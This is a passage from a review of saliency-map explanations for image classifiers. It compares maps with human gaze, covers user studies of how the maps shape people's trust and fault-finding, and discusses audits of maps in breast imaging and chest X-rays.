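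FovEx scores highest on both measures. Its lead over the 2021 rule is large on NSS but small on AUC-Judd, which suggests that the two methods rank the regions about equally well and that FovEx gains on NSS because its maps are smoother. The 2021 rule produces stray bright spots, which lower its NSS score.

The people in MIT1003 were viewing the photographs freely, while the ViT was choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of which may not fit these photographs well. There is no particular reason to expect a method that accurately shows the evidence for a class to match where people look in free viewing. The comparison may also favour FovEx because its settings come from NeVA, which Schwinn and colleagues had tested on the same dataset.

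The table has no centre-biased control like Fel and colleagues' average map, and FovEx needs one more than most methods do. Its blobs favour the centre even if they land at random. Suppose the picture's side has length 1 and a blob of width $\sigma$ is equally likely to land anywhere. Its average height at a point $(x,y)$ is

$$h(x,y) = \int_0^1 e^{-(x-u)^2/2\sigma^2}\,du \;\int_0^1 e^{-(y-v)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dv$$

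At the centre, almost the whole bell curve fits inside the picture in both directions. At a corner, only half of it fits in each direction, so the product of the two fractions is about a quarter as large. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the value at the centre is 3.99 times the value at a corner.

Panda and colleagues don't state the unit of this width. It is 15% of the side if coordinates run from 0 to 1, and 7.5% if they run from −1 to 1. The ratio is about four either way, because the centre is more than three widths from every edge. But narrower blobs leave a narrower dim border, so they gain less from centre bias. If 70% of human fixations fell in the central quarter of the picture's area and the rest were spread evenly outside it, ten random blobs of the larger width would have an NSS of roughly 0.2, close to Grad-CAM's score. Ten blobs of the smaller width would have an NSS of less than 0.1.

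The calculation leaves out the search, which moves each blob from its starting point. It is also unclear how random the starting points are. Panda and colleagues say in one passage that a search restarts at a random position when it stops improving, and in another that exploration starts at a completely random place. The search could add to the centre bias, since a window near the edge has pixels on only one side. If sharpening generally helps the classifier, the search would tend to move the window inwards, towards those pixels.

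FovEx's 0.716 is well above what random blobs would score under these assumptions, so its searches probably find places that attract people's eyes. A map that simply highlights the center of the image would be harder to beat. Suppose every pixel in the central quarter of the area has a value of 1 and every other pixel has 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a fixation inside the quarter contributes 1.73 and one outside contributes −0.58. This map matches FovEx if 56% of human fixations fall inside the quarter, and scores 1.04 if 70% do. A fixed box that doesn't depend on the picture or the network could therefore beat every method in the table.

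### Does matching gaze go with better explanations?

Panda and colleagues conclude that agreement with gaze correlates positively with explanation quality on standard measures. They report no correlation coefficient, but six of the seven methods also appear in their ImageNet results for the same ViT, which allows a rough check. Ranking the six from best to worst by NSS and by each quality measure gives a correlation of +0.77 for average drop, −0.03 for insertion and −0.83 for deletion.

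So the claim holds for average drop but not for insertion, and the relationship is reversed for deletion. There are only six data points, and the gaze and quality scores come from different pictures. The result for average drop may also be misleading, because that metric favours broad maps, which also tend to match smoothed gaze.

Shen's study and *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) also provide enough data for the same calculation. *There is More to Attention* introduces RFEM, a cleaner version of attention rollout. RFEM combines the layers separately for each head, instead of averaging the heads first as ordinary rollout does.

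RFEM then sets each value in a head's result to 1 if it is far enough above that head's average, and to 0 otherwise. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation above the average worked best. RFEM then adds up the heads' results, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention by the gradient for the class being explained.

Ayyar and colleagues tested seven methods on two sets of human data. MexCulture has gaze maps for 284 pictures of Mexican buildings, recorded while people identified the architectural style. The ViT had learned to classify the same styles. SALICON contains scenes with several objects, and people moved a mouse to show where they were looking. RFEM-Class had the highest NSS on both sets, 1.13 for MexCulture and 0.248 for SALICON.

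The next table shows how the ranking of methods by NSS correlates with their ranking on each removal score. A positive number means that methods that match people better also tend to do better on the removal test. The figures for Shen's study are based on removing up to 30% of the patches.

| Human data | What people did | Methods | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT1003 | Looked freely | 6 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
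| SALICON | Explored a scene with a mouse | 7 | −0.26 | – |
| MexCulture | Identified a building's style | 7 | +0.75 | +0.65 |
| VQA-HAT | Answered a question | 6 | +0.94 | +0.89 |

Insertion on SALICON is missing from the table because five of the seven methods had the same score. Deletion scores on SALICON were very close, between 0.312 and 0.325, so that row means little. Only the bottom row passes the usual 5% significance threshold, which requires a correlation of about 0.89 with six methods and about 0.79 with seven. Some of the methods are variants of one another, which weakens the evidence further.

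The order of the rows is still what one would expect if the task mattered. People who answer a question about a picture or identify a building's style have to find evidence for the same kind of decision the model makes. When people and the model use the same evidence, a map that matches the human maps also accurately shows what the model uses. Shen's removal test with human maps suggests that the vision-language model did use the same evidence as people.

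Human maps can do poorly even when people and the model share a task. The maps that did poorly for Liu and colleagues' classifiers came from people who were naming or explaining the objects. Before treating agreement with people as a sign of faithfulness, researchers should check that the human maps do well on a removal test with the same model.

### Should plausibility come first?

Ayyar and colleagues argue that measures of plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, because people read the maps. They have a point, since an accurate map that nobody can interpret explains nothing. Their example is AttnLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to transformers. Their main removal test measures the gap between removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first. AttnLRP scored best on this test on ImageNet, with 8.69 against 8.33 for RFEM-Class, but its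 maps have a checkerboard pattern that is hard to read. Giving up a little faithfulness for a much clearer map could be reasonable.

Similarity to gaze is a poor measure of clarity, though. A tidy patch over the grass is as easy to read as one over the dog's face, but it would get a much lower NSS. If the problem is a checkerboard, a light blur would fix it without favouring the places people look. RFEM's threshold also removes weak attention spread over many patches, so it could hide a background shortcut that shows up this way.

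One of Ayyar and colleagues' controls is another reason not to put plausibility first. The control, a blob in the middle of the picture, scored only 1.26 on the same removal test on ImageNet. They did not compare it with human gaze, but it might have scored well there because people tend to look at the centre of a picture. If plausibility came first, the blob could rank above maps that describe the network far better.

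Shen takes the opposite view, that agreement with people does not guarantee faithfulness and disagreement does not invalidate the model's evidence. In one example, the model was asked what type of court a tennis player was on. People had concentrated on the player, while the GLIMPSE map marked the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered clay. In another, people had followed the body of a rowing boat, but the map marked the oars and the splash, which are better evidence of the direction of travel, and the model again answered correctly. Both maps had negative agreement scores, yet each seems to show a sensible way to answer the question.

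This position is sounder, and it fits both the dog on the lawn and the tennis court. The two examples are weaker than the principle because they rely on the GLIMPSE map to show what the model used. One could test whether the map was right by hiding the clay, then hiding the player instead, and asking the question again each time.

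## What people conclude from the maps

People usually look at a saliency map to decide something, such as whether to believe the network or what it will do with the next picture. Even an accurate map can mislead them, because they interpret it using their own idea of how to recognise the object. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) wrote a formula for how people interpret these maps and tested it on people.

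### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang and colleagues assume that people expect a network to choose the label they would choose themselves. A saliency map can change this expectation. For each possible label, viewers imagine which regions they would have marked to justify it, and the label whose imagined map looks most like the real one becomes more believable. Bayes' rule combines the expectation with the comparison:

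$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $e$ is the map and $c$ is a label. $P(c\mid x)$ is the viewer's belief, before seeing the map, that the network chose $c$. The other term measures how well the map fits that label:

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c)\big)\big]$$

$e^P_c$ is the map the viewer would have drawn for $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. A higher $\lambda$ gives the map more weight, and Yang and colleagues chose the value that best fitted their participants' answers.

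In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a dog on a lawn with a tennis ball in front of it. The network has labelled the photograph "tennis ball", but the viewer has to guess whether the network's label was "dog" or "tennis ball".

| Region | Viewer's map for "dog" | Viewer's map for "tennis ball" | Network's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dog's body | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
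| Ball | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The network's map has a similarity of 0.16 to the viewer's map for "dog" and 0.91 to the one for "tennis ball". With $\lambda = 2$, the fit is 0.37 for "dog" and 1.68 for "tennis ball". If the viewer was initially 80% sure that the network would say "dog", then

$$P(\text{tennis ball}\mid e,x)=\frac{1.68\times 0.2}{1.68\times 0.2+0.37\times 0.8}\approx 0.53$$

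The map raises the viewer's belief in the network's real answer from 20% to 53%. The viewer is still unsure because they started with a strong expectation that the network would label the image as a person would.

### Guessing between two labels

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, of which a ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each picture, people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One was the correct label. The other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a class that it tended to confuse with the correct one. The final analysis included 46 people who saw a saliency map with each picture and 41 who didn't. The maps came from a method very close to RISE, with 1,000 masks per picture.

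Two other groups drew the maps that the theory requires. The first group, of 65 people, outlined the object named by the correct label. The second, of 72 people, outlined the regions they thought a "robot" had used to arrive at the other label. The difference in instructions is a small weakness, since only the second group had to think about a machine.

Without maps, people expected the network to choose the correct label in 73% of cases, which supports the assumption that they project their own judgement onto it. The maps changed how often they guessed the network's choice:

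| Network's answer | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (59 pictures) | 33% | 47% |
| Right (30 pictures) | 86% | 83% |

The maps clearly helped people notice when the network was wrong, though people still did slightly worse than chance on those pictures. When the network was right, the maps seem to have made people slightly less accurate, probably because a network can reach the right label from regions that look odd to a person. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

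The overall benefit of the maps depends on how often the network makes mistakes. Across this set of pictures, they improved people's guesses by about 8 percentage points. If the network had been right 77% of the time, which is typical for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same effects would have produced a gain of only about one point.

The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across the pictures. Yang and colleagues had registered their main hypotheses in advance, but not this analysis. The correlation exaggerates how well the theory explains the effect of the maps, because its predictions already include the guesses of people who saw no map. Improvement over those guesses alone is a better test. Adding the comparison of maps lowered the average squared error by 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024. The theory predicted answers better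 with cosine similarity for comparing maps than with a pixel-by-pixel difference.

### The effect of making a map look human

Adjusting the saliency method in the tennis ball example to make its maps resemble human gaze could change the scores to 1.0 for the face, 0.5 for the dog's body, 0.5 for the ball and 0 for the grass. The network would still classify the image as "tennis ball". But the new map's similarity to the viewer's map for "dog" would rise to 0.91, and its similarity to the viewer's map for "tennis ball" would fall to 0.41. Under the formula, the viewer's belief in "tennis ball" would drop to 8%, lower than with no map.

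Yang and colleagues didn't test altered maps, but their theory implies that a map altered to look human pushes people towards believing that the network agrees with them, whether or not it does. HAG-XAI could have this effect, since it can highlight evidence against a class if people tend to look there. This would be harmless if the network did agree, and could be useful if the map came to resemble what people would draw for the network's own answer, here an outline of the ball. But gaze data usually come from people who are viewing the picture freely or have the correct label in mind, so the data are biased towards the answer the viewer already expects.

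In practice, people often already have the network's label and want to know the reason for it. The map may still mislead them. If a network labels a dog correctly because of the lawn, but the map highlights the dog's face, the viewer will probably conclude that the network recognises dogs as people do and expect it to work just as well on a beach.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) describe a similar mistake. If a network predicted "grass" for a photograph of a beagle, but the map covered the beagle well enough, a viewer would decide that the network had predicted "beagle". Their experiment examined an earlier step, in which people judge whether a map fits an object. Ninety people looked at Grad-CAM maps drawn as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks. In each of 60 trials, they saw one map in nine different display settings and picked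 the versions that captured the object.

The way the maps were drawn affected whether people accepted them. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between map and object as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. When this ratio rose by 0.5, people accepted about four more of the nine versions if the maps were drawn as contours or heat maps, but only about two more if they were drawn as masks. People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, so viewers are more likely to accept broad, smooth maps like those from FovEx.

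### Experiments with a right answer

If saliency maps help people understand a network, people who see them should be better at predicting what it will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people and a VGG16 network that could detect 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new pictures, people predicted whether the network would detect the cat or the horse in it. They could first study 12 similar pictures, including some on which the network had failed. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for these examples, and half saw the network's scores for each class, so the four groups saw maps, scores, both or neither.

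People who saw maps correctly predicted the network's answers on new pictures 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, where guessing would give about seven. Seeing the maps made people more likely to mention the highlighted features when asked what the network was sensitive to, but noticing these features did little to help them predict its answers.

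Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 participants a more practical task: deciding whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a picture correctly. About half judged ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. All participants saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence score, and some saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the regions that best support the label), or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. A control group also saw a heat map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

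| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct decisions (%) | Dogs: correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heat map, so a map unrelated to the classifier was about as useful as a real explanation. The similar pictures helped more than Grad-CAM. On the dogs, Extremal Perturbation and the similar pictures made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. Two thirds of the labels in these tests were wrong, partly because Nguyen and colleagues included pictures altered to fool the network. Anyone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was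 on the dogs.

Maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the normal mix of easy and hard cases. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also had heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But the group with the map of the eye-catching object also beat the rule by at least about six points, so some of the benefit may come from pointing out the object, not from explaining the network. On the dog pictures, people with confidence scores or heat maps did worse than a similar rule.

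Nguyen and colleagues also found that three automatic scores, tested as predictors of how useful a map would be, correlated poorly with people's accuracy. All three measure how well a map overlaps with a box that people drew around the object, so the finding is evidence against using plausibility to predict usefulness. It does not cover deletion or insertion scores. However, Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, cites four studies in which faithfulness scores didn't match people's performance either. A map can describe the network accurately and still lack the information a person needs for a particular task, so this mismatch doesn't make the faithfulness scores wrong.

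*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with explanations built into their design, using nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw separate maps for four possible classes, with the class names hidden so that they had to rely on the maps. They did better than chance overall, but not for every method, and not for both correct and incorrect predictions. Explanations also increased people's trust in the network's predictions, even incorrect ones, and did not differ enough for people to tell which predictions were correct.

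### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

Many researchers ask people for their opinion of a map, which is easier than testing what people can do with it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed input-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training (on pictures altered to cause mistakes), and the third had adversarial training plus a layer that blurs some of its internal feature maps.

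The students rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table compares these ratings with the networks' accuracy and with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
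|---|---|---|---|
| Rated sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rated trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

Ratings rose by more than a point, while the faithfulness score barely changed. The students also placed more trust in networks that were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Those networks resisted attacks much better, but the students could not see that in a map.

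The students seem to have rated the maps by appearance, since they called the ones from the ordinary network too noisy and praised the smoothest ones for matching the object better. They could do this without knowing which pixels the network had used, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the ratings can only measure plausibility. A noisy map may even be the accurate one for a network that responds to scattered pixels. Adding Nguyen and colleagues' control, a map of the eye-catching object, would have shown how highly people rate a tidy map with no information about the classifier.

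Two other recent studies deal with models that match pictures to text. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the regions of an artwork that they considered relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven saliency maps for it. This again measures plausibility. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries did a stricter task. Each saw maps for 31 photographs containing at least two different objects and had to say which object the model was focusing on, without knowing the text used to make the map. This task has a right answer, so an attractive map of the wrong object would fail. But a program that outlined whatever object the text named would get a perfect score without using the model, so the task can't establish faithfulness either.

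### Why results differ between tasks

Müller's systematic review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications, found by a search in February 2024. In 47 of the studies, people who had maps were compared with people who had no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of these 47 studies, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts total more than 47 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. The counts don't reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of all 68 studies reported statistical tests.

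How much the maps helped depended mainly on whether people were answering questions about the network or about the picture. Maps often helped people detect a network's biases, but rarely helped them classify pictures themselves. They tended to be more useful for questions about the network when it had made a mistake, and for questions about the picture when the network was correct. The choice of saliency method mattered less than Müller had expected.

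Whether maps help people depends on the task, as three experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2021) illustrate. As Müller describes them, people had to predict the network's label in all three. Maps helped them detect a bias and learn how the network distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but did not help them understand why it kept confusing two similar species of fox.

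Yang and colleagues' formula offers a simple explanation for the failure with the foxes. A person would probably mark the same regions for both species, such as the face and ears. The real map then fits both labels equally well, so it doesn't change the viewer's original guess. A dog and a tennis ball are in different parts of the picture, so the map can distinguish between those labels.

### How maps mislead

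Fel objects that saliency maps show where a network looks but not what it detects there, and this limitation matters in practice. Müller reviews an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which people estimated a person's age from a photograph. Saliency maps did not make them more accurate, and it made no difference whether the maps were real or distorted. The participants presumably already knew where to look but had difficulty turning wrinkles into an age. In six publications, researchers added information about what the network had detected, for example by showing similar pictures from the dataset. All of them found this more helpful than the saliency map alone.

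Viewers tend to supply the reason that a map leaves out. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a map of a photograph in which the network correctly found a train. The map highlights the area below the train, and they suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. That is a sensible guess, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to gravel or any set of parallel lines. Balayn and colleagues, whose study Müller includes, found that people assumed highlighted features were relevant if the prediction was correct and irrelevant if it was wrong. Some AI experts also stopped looking for faults after finding one that seemed to explain a few examples.

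Saliency maps for different classes can be nearly identical. A patch over an animal's face looks equally reassuring whether the predicted species is correct or a similar but wrong one. This was probably the problem with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study, and it may also explain why participants in HIVE couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The most serious risk is that a map makes people trust a wrong prediction, which Kim and colleagues observed directly. Müller's review reports that Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily understood maps could lead people to agree with the network whether or not it was right. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more with predictions the network was unsure of, and less with those it was confident about. But Müller notes that several studies found little difference between good maps and deliberately poor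 ones, so a human-like map may not always be more persuasive.

These findings seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' result that maps helped people notice mistakes, but the tasks were different. Yang's participants didn't know the network's answer and had to weigh two labels against the map. Someone who has already seen the network's label may only check whether the map is compatible with it, and a map that covers the main object is compatible with many wrong labels.

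### Where maps helped people find faults

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from networks that use the wrong part of the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People first saw some of its predictions and said whether they trusted it. After they saw maps of the same predictions, their trust fell, as it should have. But the experiment had no comparison group without maps, and the fault was unusually obvious.

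Later studies had better controls. In two by Adebayo and colleagues, which Müller reviews, participants decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. Those who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend a sound one. Many still didn't reject the biased classifier outright, and the researchers concluded that the maps were of limited value. The maps helped with misleading correlations, but not with wrong labels in the training data or with a network whose weights had been reset. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels.

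This pattern makes sense because the feature behind a misleading correlation is often in a visible part of the image. People expect a map for a wolf to highlight the animal, so they revise their opinion when it highlights snow. A map doesn't conflict with their expectations in this way when the shortcut is on the object itself, like the glint in the husky's eyes.

Professional developers also reported in interviews that they use maps to come up with ideas about what a network relies on and to look for weaknesses. A map can be inconclusive and still be useful for this if the developer then tests the idea by changing the picture. Maps are less reliable for showing that a network doesn't rely on something. Achtibat and colleagues, also in Müller's review, asked people whether a network relied on an artefact in its data. Grad-CAM maps helped people recognise when it did, but helped less when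 it didn't. With Integrated Gradients, people did no better than chance.

Saliency maps can also teach people to tell similar categories of images apart. In two studies, showing learners the maps as feedback during training improved their accuracy on a later test. The learners needed to know where the distinguishing features were, and heat maps provide that kind of information. Following the maps helped because they came from networks that were classifying correctly.

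## Audits in medical imaging

A radiologist can outline the lesion, the area of diseased tissue, on a medical scan, and researchers can check whether a saliency map falls inside the outline. Mistakes are also more serious here than with photographs of dogs, because a map that highlights a tumour may persuade a doctor to accept a diagnosis that the network based on something else. Two 2026 audits, both of breast scans, tested what the networks used as well as what the maps highlighted.

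### Removal tests on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, explained the predictions of a classifier that sorts MRI scans of a single breast into no lesion, benign and malignant. A ViT processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the results into one prediction. The classifier was mediocre, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans, and caught only 53% of the malignant cases.

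The audit compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout each produce the same map for every class on a given image. The other five use the gradient of a chosen class's score. Two of these are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and feature values at each position instead of averaging the gradients first. The other three, Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout, combine gradients with attention.

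The deletion test used four ways of removing a patch. Three of them paint over it with a very dark value, a very bright value or the lowest value in that scan. The very dark and very bright values lie far outside the range of the real scans. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and stops the transformer from using the patch in its attention computation. Lower scores are better:

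| Order of removal | Very dark | Very bright | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The table leaves out GMAR because the article gives two different scores for it under attention masking.)

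Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filler, but their results show a weaker dependence. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places in every column, never more than 0.010 apart, and HiResCAM is always last of the four. The filler mainly changed whether any method looked better than a random order, and with the very dark filler none clearly did.

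They recommend attention masking because it removes a patch without creating an unnatural picture. However, filling patches with the lowest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from the random order almost as well, so the main problem may have been using fill values that never occur in a real scan. If so, patch removal could also work for CNNs, where attention masking isn't possible, if the fill values are realistic.

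The class that a map explains made a bigger difference. Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with the two methods that ignore the class. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336, the joint best, to 0.475, the worst of any method. Last-layer attention scored 0.407. The averaged versions also used the absolute size of the gradients, which may explain part of Grad-CAM's change. Still, much of the gradient methods' advantage seems to come from information about the class, and Poolpol and colleagues recommend evaluating the two kinds of method separately.

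They also mention two choices they did not vary: the size of the removed regions, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one. The second choice could matter a lot here, because the two classes differ whenever the classifier is wrong, which was 43% of the time.

In their malignant example, every class-specific map highlights the lesion, although the methods' average scores differ widely. They advise running removal tests before interpreting such maps clinically, and they advise against judging the maps by whether they look medically sensible.

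### Saliency maps in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue and many lesions both look white on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so lesions are harder to see in dense breasts. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tests whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study used 1,345 views of malignant lesions from 751 patients, and three kinds of CNN trained to tell malignant from benign lesions. It explained the CNNs' outputs with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blurs a 12.5 mm window at each position and records how far the malignancy score falls.

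One measure was whether the map's peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. The other, the energy lift, compares the average saliency inside the lesion with the average in the rest of the breast. Leaving out a small correction that keeps the value finite,

$$\lambda_E=\log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B\setminus M|}$$

where $E$ is the lesion's share of the total saliency, $|M|$ is the lesion's area and $|B\setminus M|$ is the area of the rest of the breast. If a lesion covers 1% of the breast and receives 4% of the saliency, the ratio is about 4 and the energy lift about 2 bits. A uniform map scores zero for a lesion of any size.

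The maps were clearly worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions there and 58% elsewhere. But the two groups had different cancers. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. That difference alone would produce a gap of about $0.27\times1.81\approx0.5$ bits. Jaheen therefore used regression to compare similar cases, adjusting for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other factors:

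| Method | Unadjusted gap (bits) | Adjusted, same correction for all methods | Adjusted, separate correction for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

In the planned analysis, only occlusion still had a significant gap (p = 0.040), and most of that gap came from one network, EfficientNet. Jaheen later added an exploratory analysis with separate corrections, which a statistical check favoured. No gap was significant with those corrections.

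Adjusting for lesion type may remove part of density's effect, though. If dense tissue hides masses, the cancers radiologists find in dense breasts will more often be calcifications, so the difference in lesion type is partly caused by density. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused, Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts received worse maps.

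The first of three controls that help to locate the cause is a map of conspicuous spots, made without a classifier by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, about half of Grad-CAM's unadjusted gap, so the lesions there stand out less. All three saliency methods had larger gaps, but after correction for multiple tests only occlusion's was significantly larger than the map's.

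The second control replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. The density gap then disappeared for Grad-CAM and for Integrated Gradients, which Jaheen tested only on ResNet-50. The scoring itself is therefore unlikely to have created the gap.

The third control tests whether the classifier uses the lesion at all. It fills in the lesion and a 5 mm border from the surrounding tissue, measures how far the malignancy score falls, and subtracts the average fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If filling in the lesion lowers the score by 0.9 and filling in the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the classifier's reliance on the lesion is 0.7.

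Reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment. If the classifiers used those lesions less, a map that highlights them less may be the accurate one, and the fault is in the classifier. The figure may also be lower because the tissue around a lesion in a dense breast is often white too, so the filled-in patch can still look much like a lesion.

The images are digitised film, and the dataset contains only lesions that a radiologist had found, so the results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely. Jaheen recommends that audits report all three controls and, for each classifier, the gap before and after adjustment.

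### What overlap with the lesion can show

A map can be on or off the lesion, and the network may or may not use the lesion:

| | Network uses the lesion | Network does not use the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Map on the lesion** | The map is right about the lesion | The map hides a shortcut |
| **Map off the lesion** | The map makes a sound network look faulty | The map is right to leave the lesion out |

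Comparing a saliency map with an expert's outline of a lesion shows whether the map highlights the lesion. Finding out whether the network uses the lesion requires testing the network, for instance by hiding the lesion, as Jaheen did. Overlap with the outline therefore supports the map only if there is independent evidence that the network uses the outlined region.

Overlap can even favour the worse saliency method. Suppose a network recognises pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in 100 X-rays. It uses the air itself in 60 of them and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, in the other 40. A method that always highlights the air has perfect overlap but is wrong about what the network used in 40 of the X-rays. A second method that highlights the air in the 60 and the tube in the 40 is right every time but has lower overlap. The chest tube is a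 realistic shortcut. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions it as a cue that may lie mostly outside the outlined region.

A map that correctly shows whether the network used the lesion may still be wrong about the rest of the image. A network could use both the lesion and a hospital's marker in the corner, and a map that highlights only the lesion would miss the marker. If the network used a tube instead of the lesion, a map could correctly leave out the lesion but wrongly highlight the patient's shoulder.

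Researchers still infer what a model uses from what its saliency map highlights. *CORA* (2026) presents a model that assesses coronary artery disease from CT scans. Its Grad-CAM maps were strongest at suspected plaques, the deposits that narrow an artery, and the article concludes that the model understands the anatomy and does not rely on misleading background cues. The maps cannot establish that, but hiding first the plaques and then the background would test it. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* is more cautious about its maps of bone X-rays, noting that highlighted areas may reflect normal anatomy or image artefacts that happen to correlate with the label.

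### Chest X-ray benchmarks

Most earlier audits used chest X-rays and measured overlap. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a second group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 was generally the best combination of method and network. In the preprint, its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and the peak of its saliency map fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often.

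The results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings. This is expected, because its 14×14 grid is stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels a side. Agreement between experts was also limited. Their highest average overlap was 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

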